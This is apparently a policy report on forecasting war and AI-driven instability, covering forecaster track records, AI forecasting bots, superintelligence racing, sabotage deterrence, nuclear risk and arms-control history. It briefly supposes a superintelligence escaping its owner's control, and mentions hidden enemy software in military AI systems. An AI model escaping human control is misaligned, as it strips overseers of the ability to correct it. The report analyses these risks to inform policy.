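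Specialists in borders had no such advantage. They gave the borders that changed within 25 years an average 37 per cent chance of changing, slightly less than the non-specialists' 41 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the underlying science explains the difference. Well-understood physics and engineering determine what a state needs to build a bomb, but nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a region will secede. This fits Wohlstetter's finding that Americans could predict when the Soviet Union would finish a missile launcher much better than they could predict how many more it would start.

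The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only three countries changed their nuclear status. The statistical test compares 126 pairs of scores, but these come from 42 questions at three horizons, and most of the countries appear in both years. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, at about one country a minute. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm.

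The specialists still did better when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that tested nuclear weapons, or added Iran and other states that intelligence agencies were watching. This suggests that their advantage did not come merely from knowing enough to rule out Sweden and Brazil. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea, which tested nine years later, was five to ten years away.

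Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' judgements. Does the state have an active weapons programme? Does it think its survival is threatened? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop? The last three are about what the state wants and how others could influence it, factors that Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear powers largely left out.

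The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists said 5 per cent within ten years and 11 per cent within 25, while the others said 13 and 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). The two groups gave almost the same estimates for longer periods, about 30 per cent within 50 years and 40 per cent within 100, so we can't use the specialists' better record to narrow the range of estimates.

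The Brier score also adds only a fairly small penalty for dismissing a disaster that then happens. A forecaster who gave the disaster a 1 per cent chance scores 0.98, and one who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.81. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more clearly, at 4.6 and 2.3. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophes because it gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero.

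### Early warning of wars

Other researchers forecast violence with statistical models. A leading example is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it predicts how many people will die in conflicts involving a government, from 1 to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. It covers the whole world and updates often to avoid blind spots, according to CORDIS's *The Violence Early-Warning System*.

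The system used to predict only whether deaths would pass a threshold, so it treated a skirmish just above the threshold the same as a major war. *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) describes the change to predicting the number of deaths. In 2023 PRIO invited other researchers to forecast a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

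Any such model has to be judged against the assumption that recent violence will continue. Suppose 20 of 200 countries are at war this year. Next year two of those wars end and two new ones begin elsewhere. Someone who assumes no change will be right about 196 countries but will miss both new wars. A model can therefore improve overall accuracy only slightly, and it is mostly useful in the few places where violence starts, stops or changes sharply.

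When the VIEWS team ran a competition to predict changes in violence in Africa, a simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry. Forecasts like these are useful to an aid agency deciding where to send food next year. But most of the conflicts used to train these models are civil wars, and there is no past war between great nuclear powers to train them on. A forecast three years ahead would also give little time to change a weapons programme.

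### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group Tetlock works with, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It put 172 questions, many about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have resolved so far.

Superforecasters and subject experts both badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The tournament asked how well AI would do on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a 9.7 per cent chance, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts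 8.6 per cent.

The forecasters also overestimated some technological progress. The median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that some forecasting experts think four surprises about AI may be closer to one mistake than to four, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. But forecasters have kept making the mistake. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. That forecast soon proved too low.

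Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual. It may also have been more accurate than predicting no change, but it was not more accurate than predicting that trends would continue.

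The organisers had hoped that forecasters' short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risks to trust, but so far they have found no relationship between that accuracy and those views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of debate barely changed either group's views. A government cannot yet use the two groups' track records to choose between them.

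### AI forecasters

AI has become very good at short-range forecasting. AI forecasting programs use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to search for news, weigh it and produce a probability. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal cup, open to people and machines, with new topical questions each week. The current cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). In the summer cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won.

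Metaculus also compares its ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar result in July 2026, using human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment to bring them up to date. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It says it has not seen AI match its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small.

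The main benefit of AI forecasting for governments may be its lower cost. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, while an AI can answer as many questions as a government wants to ask. But the tournaments that have tested AI cover events a few months away, and nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast decades ahead.

### What a forecast has to predict

These results are only partial evidence that anyone can foresee a vicious cycle. Wars between great powers are too rare for us to learn much from forecasters' scores. If the risk of nuclear war were 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without one would be 28 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 98 per cent. The absence of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 is therefore only about 3.5 times as likely under the lower risk, although the higher risk is 50 times as large.

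Whether a cycle develops also depends on what governments do, so they need to know how likely war is if they sign a treaty and if they don't. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Even an accurate answer can mislead governments about a treaty's effect. Rivals whose relations are already improving are more likely to sign, so a lower risk of war after a treaty may have nothing to do with the treaty. The institute is studying this problem with the computer strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can go back and change a single decision in the game, which they can't do with a historical event such as Haldane's visit to Berlin.

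New technologies are also hard to forecast. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust from there, but a new weapon may have no close precedent. Even when it will arrive is hard to predict. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which 38 to 39 per cent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones did.

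How much this matters depends on what forecasters are trying to predict. In June 1914, someone might have predicted a specific event, such as Germany declaring war on Russia on 1 August. They might instead have predicted a type of danger, such as generals wanting to fight sooner when they see a rival growing stronger. Or they might have predicted a period of vulnerability, such as the years before Russia was due to finish enlarging its army in 1917, when the pressure on Germany would be worst.

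Steering away from instability always requires knowing the type of danger, because otherwise nobody knows what to change. It seldom requires predicting the specific event, and by the time anyone can name the date, little can be done except manage the crisis. Knowing the type of danger is sometimes enough. A government that understands why multiple-warhead missiles in silos are dangerous can put them on submarines without knowing when the next crisis will come. A ban or a delay also requires a rough idea of the timing, as Senator Brooke's proposed halt to missile tests did.

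Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk grows over time. An event with a 20 per cent chance in each five-year period, for example, has a 67 per cent chance over 25 years. Most forecasters in their study whose first estimate was 10 per cent or more raised it too little as the period lengthened, although the nuclear specialists came closest to the right figures. Governments may therefore underrate a moderate danger that lasts for decades.

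Short-range forecasts can help a government notice when a period of vulnerability is about to begin. In 1960 nobody could have named the year in which the superpowers would lose their chance to ban MIRVs. By 1967 a government could usefully have asked forecasters whether the United States would test a missile with several warheads within 12 months. Superforecasters and AI systems now answer questions about the next year well, at least when the programme isn't too secret, and AI makes it easy to ask them again every month.

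## What instabilities are predicted from advanced AI, and how strong are the predictions?

Most predictions about AI and war describe a type of danger rather than a specific event with a date. They would be easier for governments to act on if they included a trigger, a rough time frame and an early warning sign, and were supported by some evidence beyond deduction from assumptions. Many of the predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people.

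### A race that invites attack

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions. AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the racers' main assumptions about superintelligence and argue that they lead towards war. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

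1. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. States put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A state can tell when a rival is getting close to building it.
4. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories could stop the project, and might not lead to all-out war.
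5. So the state that is behind has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

This is an extreme form of the commitment problem behind preventive war, because the winner could not make a binding promise to spare the loser. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. First, the rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it would not be racing. Second, the leader might keep its project secret, which they think is unlikely because outsiders can watch energy use, supply chains and researchers. Third, the rival might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

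The second premise looks the weakest. A government can hear predictions of superintelligence and not believe them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Karl Mueller writes that China might be content to follow closely, letting American companies reach AGI first, then copying what they did and trying to put it to better use. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

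The fourth premise is also doubtful, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They also think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself faster and faster.

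There is a little evidence besides the theoretical argument. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to military force, but those players did not risk the losses of a real war. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

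Supporters and opponents of racing also disagree about what kind of game the two countries are playing. The figures below show what each outcome is worth to one of the players.

| | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, as racers see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman see it | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

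In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, while in the trust dilemma it does best by doing the same as its rival. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers for the trust dilemma, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. These numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent if the payoff from mutual restraint is 3 instead of 10. So even if Katzke and Futerman are right that states face a trust dilemma, the trust needed for restraint could be small or large.

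Which game it is depends mostly on whether winning alone would be good for the winner. Katzke and Futerman think it would not, because a system able to overpower any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and because the few people who controlled it could take over their own country. But they also show how fear can lead a country to build one anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it.

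Sarah Kreps argues in an essay that a long, murky approach to AGI would be more dangerous than a quick one, because states miscalculate most when they can't tell how far a rival has got. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that haste causes accidents and crises. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results. But Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, so a fast race might also be murky.

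### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to act against a rival that seems about to win, but they think the threat could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that makes a bid for dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project, so it doesn't try. Their ladder of responses has five rungs:

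1. Spying on AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling the training of a new model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI powers, because big AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

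Sabotage can deter only if states can detect a dangerous project. As Kreps points out, progress in AI lies largely in data, private code and computing clusters, and outsiders can't count it the way they count missiles. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. A rival's spies have a 90 per cent chance of spotting that one, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average they will suspect 2.8 projects, of which 1.9 are harmless, so a government that sabotaged every suspect would be wrong about two times in three.

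Even with perfect information, it would be unclear when a commercial AI project had become a bid for dominance, because nobody has agreed on the criteria. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a data centre used for such a bid may also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was complying. They admit that this is speculative. It would also require considerable cooperation, although they present deterrence as working without lengthy treaty negotiations.

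It is also unclear whether such threats would make rivals calmer. A country with well-hidden nuclear weapons can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, so each side has a reason to move early. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide sabotage. For the same reason, a government whose training run turned out badly by chance might blame its rival. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI projects would be cheap enough to try even with little chance of success, and that threats of retaliation deter less when the victim can't prove who did it.

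The most likely result may therefore be a lot of low-level sabotage, with little restraint on either side. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium. If cyberattacks on an AI project failed in the same way, the attacker would have to give up or escalate to physical attacks on a nuclear-armed state.

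### Finding the hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence works best when each side has weapons that the other can't find. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to stop the weapons that survived a first strike. A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act before that happened.

James Fearon, the political scientist whose bargaining model explains preventive war, doubts that AI could make a disarming strike possible. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the strike. Suppose a state hides its weapons in 40 places, and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 40 is 13 per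 cent. If AI raises the 95 per cent to 99, that chance rises to 67 per cent, which still leaves a one in three chance that some weapons survive for retaliation.

Fearon's essay notes that the defender can also respond, for example by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, and cutting command systems off from outside networks. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. Fearon concludes that getting to AGI first would not let a country safely invade a nuclear power, so panic and preventive attacks are unwarranted.

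Fearon's argument is strong against the claim that AI will abolish nuclear deterrence, but weaker against the claim that AI will make deterrence more dangerous. Several of his countermeasures are themselves alarming. He accepts that states might have to run risks to restore their deterrents, and that the temptation to strike first could make an intense crisis worse. Russia has already taken risks to preserve its deterrent. Its fears about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

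Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. The United States expanded its arsenal to counter a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and a state could just as easily respond to an AI breakthrough that had not happened. This prediction is better supported than the prediction of a successful disarming strike, because it requires only that governments repeat a mistake they have made before.

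A state that fears a sudden attack may also hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. Several governments have since given assurances about human control over nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control. A weaker state that was falling behind would be the most tempted to automate launch decisions.

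### Accidents at machine speed

Automated forces might start or widen a war that no leader wanted. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes how this could happen even if every military would rather keep people in charge. If one side's weapons react faster without human approval, the other side has to automate too or risk losing. Eventually the fighting moves too fast for political leaders to follow or stop.

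Something similar has happened in finance, where programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", which are sudden, violent price swings. Regulators responded with rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. Rival states have no regulator, so they would have to agree on any such pause themselves.

Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. People checked each one and ruled it out. An automated system that judged 99.9 per cent of them correctly would still have made about one mistake. The consequences would depend on what the system could do without human approval.

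Rushed testing makes accidents more likely. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers were under pressure to stay on schedule. They ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow, and that airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people. AI companies have shortened their testing too. Brundage writes that outside testers now usually get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He thinks more mature safety procedures explain part of the change and competition explains the rest.

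Mueller's reason for doubt is the strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders have generally had time to decide whether an incident was worth fighting over. But that evidence comes from a period when people made nearly all the decisions, and AI is predicted to change that. Fearon suggests that AI might even make leaders more cautious, because neither side can be confident that a complicated attack will work if its own systems might contain the enemy's hidden software.

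### Small wars as testing grounds

Many of the new weapons are already in use in Ukraine. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia's Lancet drones carry American-designed chips that help them recognise a target in the last stage of flight. According to Kempkey and colleagues, China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Iran uses what it learns from how its designs perform in Ukraine to improve the weapons it passes to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Other militaries have seen the results and are spending more on autonomous weapons and on defences against drones.

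Kempkey and colleagues are close to certain about this spread, but much less sure that it makes war between great powers more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones have arguably helped the defender by inflicting very heavy losses on large armoured attacks. Kempkey and colleagues also accept that much of the new spending might have happened without any particular war.

Small wars could also draw great powers in directly. For this route, Kempkey and colleagues multiply four quantities: the number of small wars, the share that attract great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that start to escalate, and the share of those that nobody manages to de-escalate. They acknowledge that dozens of Cold War proxy wars never led to a direct war between the superpowers, but argue that the danger was high and governments managed it, sometimes barely.

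The historical record can't show whether these predictions are right, as an example with mostly invented figures illustrates. Suppose there are 60 small wars a year, close to the 61 that researchers counted in 2024. If a tenth attract rival great powers, 30 per cent of those start to escalate, and governments calm 99 per cent of the dangerous cases, the risk of a great-power war is about 1.8 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 40 years without one would be about 48 per cent, so it would not be surprising that the Cold War passed without one. If AI made governments slightly worse at handling crises, cutting their success rate from 99 to 97 per cent, the annual risk would triple and the chance of 40 years without a great-power war would fall to about 11 per cent.

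Kempkey and colleagues fear such a loss because AI could give leaders less time to decide and spread many convincing fakes during a crisis, whereas Cold War leaders had hours to decide and direct lines to each other. AI could also improve early warning. They say they are more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size, which may be small.

### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used the definition from Wallace's 1979 study, which counted growth in military spending of more than 10 per cent a year as an arms race, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre thought the competition was better described as a security dilemma, and that AI was more like electricity than like a missile.

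He was right by that definition, but it could easily miss a race in AI. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending every year from $5 billion and changed nothing else, the annual increase would not have reached 10 per cent of the defence budget until the fifth doubling. Most spending on AI is also private. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in training AI had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Scharre had already argued that including private spending makes the total larger but harder to describe as spending on arms. That argument is less convincing if the same models can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

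American politicians now talk openly about an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and in 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. But Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd if it were in a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a race with China comes almost entirely from Americans, and that technology companies do much of the lobbying.

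The situation in late 2026 is probably best described as an intense commercial race within a growing military rivalry between the United States and China. There is only weak public evidence that both governments are racing to superintelligence, but the situation could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it concludes that the United States is doing so.

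### Grading the predictions

| Prediction | Trigger | Time frame | Early sign | Evidence beyond deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader in an AI race faces attack | A rival seems close to a decisive lead | None | Threats against data centres, though the most dangerous plans would be secret | War games, and past plans to attack nuclear programmes |
| Threats of sabotage prevent a bid for dominance | A project that rivals consider dangerous, with no agreed threshold | Supposedly now | Hard to see, since success means that nothing happens | Comparison with nuclear deterrence and Stuxnet |
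| AI weakens nuclear deterrence | A real or imagined advance in tracking hidden weapons | None | New decoys, new delivery systems, automated launch | Russia's response to missile defence |
| Automated systems escalate by accident | A false alarm or mistaken attack in a crisis | None | Shorter tests and less human approval | False alarms, flash crashes and weapons accidents |
| Small wars spread military AI and sharpen rivalry | New weapons succeed in battle | Spread already under way | Arms transfers and spending | Strong for the spread, weak for great-power war |

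The predictions about accidents and small wars are the strongest, because people can already observe the first steps toward them. The prediction of preventive attack has the clearest logic but depends on the most assumptions, and nobody wants to see the events that would test it. The prediction that the threat of sabotage will deter bids for dominance is the hardest to test. If no state makes a bid, the threat may have worked, or perhaps no state intended to make one.

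None of the predictions about war between great powers gives a usable date. The 2025 collection contains conflicting forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away.

### How fast could power shift?

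The risk of preventive war depends more on how fast power shifts than on when, because a rival can tolerate a gradual loss of power more easily than a sudden one. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if AI improves gradually, other states can keep up, or interfere long before anyone has a decisive lead. The danger is greatest if AI takes over AI research and suddenly makes progress much faster.

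Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of this are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. How far it will go is highly uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that they cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a tenfold speed-up could fit a decade of AI development into a year.

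If progress became ten times as fast, a rival that stayed six months behind would be behind by as much progress as used to take five years. A lead that nobody had worried about could become frightening even if it was still only six months.

Faster AI research does not automatically bring military power, however. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also argue that AI does very well on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks is growing. Whether an attack would disarm a nuclear power is extremely hard to check in advance. Fearon similarly stresses that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree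 with each other.

These delays are much shorter for software. An AI system that found weaknesses in an enemy's command networks could be useful within days, without a factory, and Fearon concedes that such a one-sided advantage could greatly strengthen conventional forces for a time. If AI does cause a sudden shift in power, the shift would probably appear first in cyber operations.

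## When has early action prevented or slowed a cycle?

Since at least 1899, governments have tried to restrain new weapons early. Most of the bans that lasted covered one narrow use of a technology and were adopted when no army or navy relied on it. Weapons that governments already relied on have been much harder to restrain.

### The balloon ban of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar craft for five years. Armies had long used balloons for observation, but nobody could steer one well enough to bomb a chosen target. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army officer, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that bombs from a drifting balloon would fall on anyone, whereas bombs from later aircraft might hit their targets and shorten a war.

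The 1899 Hague ban on dropping explosives from the air probably changed nothing. Governments accepted it when such attacks had little military use, and it lapsed in 1905, two years after the Wright brothers first flew. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. An expiry date is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it lets governments reconsider once they know more, but in this case several governments learned that bombing might work and then declined to renew the ban.

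The 1899 Hague conference banned shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, during the First World War, Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead, which arguably kept to the wording of the ban, and before long both sides were firing gas shells. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) describes efforts to ban poison gas as a response to its use in that war, although the 1899 ban preceded it.

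### Three bans that have held

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentines fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Several countries already had the ships, aircraft and huts needed for military bases. In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and it sets the territorial claims aside without settling them. The parties may inspect each other's stations at any time.

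The Antarctic Treaty has held for more than 65 years. When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the war did not spread into the area the treaty covers. Without the treaty, Britain, Argentina and Chile would probably have kept building rival outposts. A superpower arms race there seems much less likely to have happened, because Antarctica is far from anything the superpowers wanted to attack or defend.

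The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit came out of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* describes as the first impetus for true nuclear arms control. Both superpowers supported a United Nations resolution against such weapons in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the ban legally binding. Satellites were then ten years old, and either superpower could have put a bomb on one. The treaty does not provide for inspections of objects in orbit. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), American officials were content to rely on their own intelligence, and a 1966 report found that a programme to put nuclear weapons in orbit would be extremely difficult to hide.

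There is no public evidence that any state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the Soviet Union came close to breaking the Outer Space Treaty's ban. It deployed a missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circle, and the United States chose not to call this a violation. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Even without the treaty, states would probably have put few bombs in orbit, because an orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, costs more than a missile in a silo, and is harder to control.

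Blinding lasers were much closer to being used in war. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one. That October, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month. The ban has no inspections, and it allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. Since then, there has been no clear case of an army using a weapon designed to blind. Of the three bans, this one probably changed the most, since at least two countries had working weapons and lasers have become far cheaper.

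### Did states give up only what they did not want?

Sceptics say that governments ban only the weapons they have no use for. Governments do have selfish reasons for signing treaties. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and gaining an advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

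Sceptics argue that early bans succeed only on weapons that governments did not much want. A fair test is whether anyone had spent serious money on the weapon before the ban. By that test, the sceptics are right about the balloon ban and mostly right about the ban on orbital weapons, since the Soviet Union kept the one orbital weapon it had paid for. They are partly right about Antarctica, where governments wanted territory more than bases. The ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence against them, although armies had other ways to disable a soldier and could keep lasers that dazzle temporarily.

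A government may want a weapon only because it expects its rival to have one. Suppose it loses 2 units by building the weapon and 10 if only its rival has one. It will then build if it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do so. If a treaty lowers that estimate from 30 per cent to 10 on both sides, neither will build. This plausibly explains the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In the early 1960s each superpower could imagine the other's bombs passing overhead, but neither had much reason to put them there first.

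So the sceptics' argument limits what we can learn from these bans, but does not make them worthless. The bans show that governments can avoid an arms race that nobody is eager to join, though they are much weaker evidence about weapons that generals expect to win wars with.

### What inspectors see

Two states that would both gain from an arms limit may still be unable to check it safely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals so seldom agree to limits, when a deal could preserve the balance of power and save them the expense of arming. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't account for why states so often refuse inspections that could remove that fear.

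They argue that inspectors learn more than they came to check. For example, a team that visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. For a deal to work, inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned.

Suppose a state would gain 6 by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. Now suppose the deal is worth 5 to the inspecting state, but what its inspectors learn by accident gives it a military advantage worth 1 for every ten percentage points of detection. Once detection passes 50 per cent, the inspecting state would rather attack. No detection rate is acceptable to both sides, so there is no deal. If a better inspection method halved what inspectors learn by accident, any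 detection rate of 60 per cent or more would work.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Rivals can also do without inspectors when spies and satellites provide enough information.

Coe and Vaynman examine the case of Iraq in the 1990s. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at these sites in particular, and American officials took this as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been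 avoided if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. That goes too far, since some people in Washington wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is better evidence, because the same two states first failed and then succeeded in reaching an agreement on the same weapons. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union agreed, but by then it had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to him and how much to the sensor.

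### Which technologies are easiest to limit

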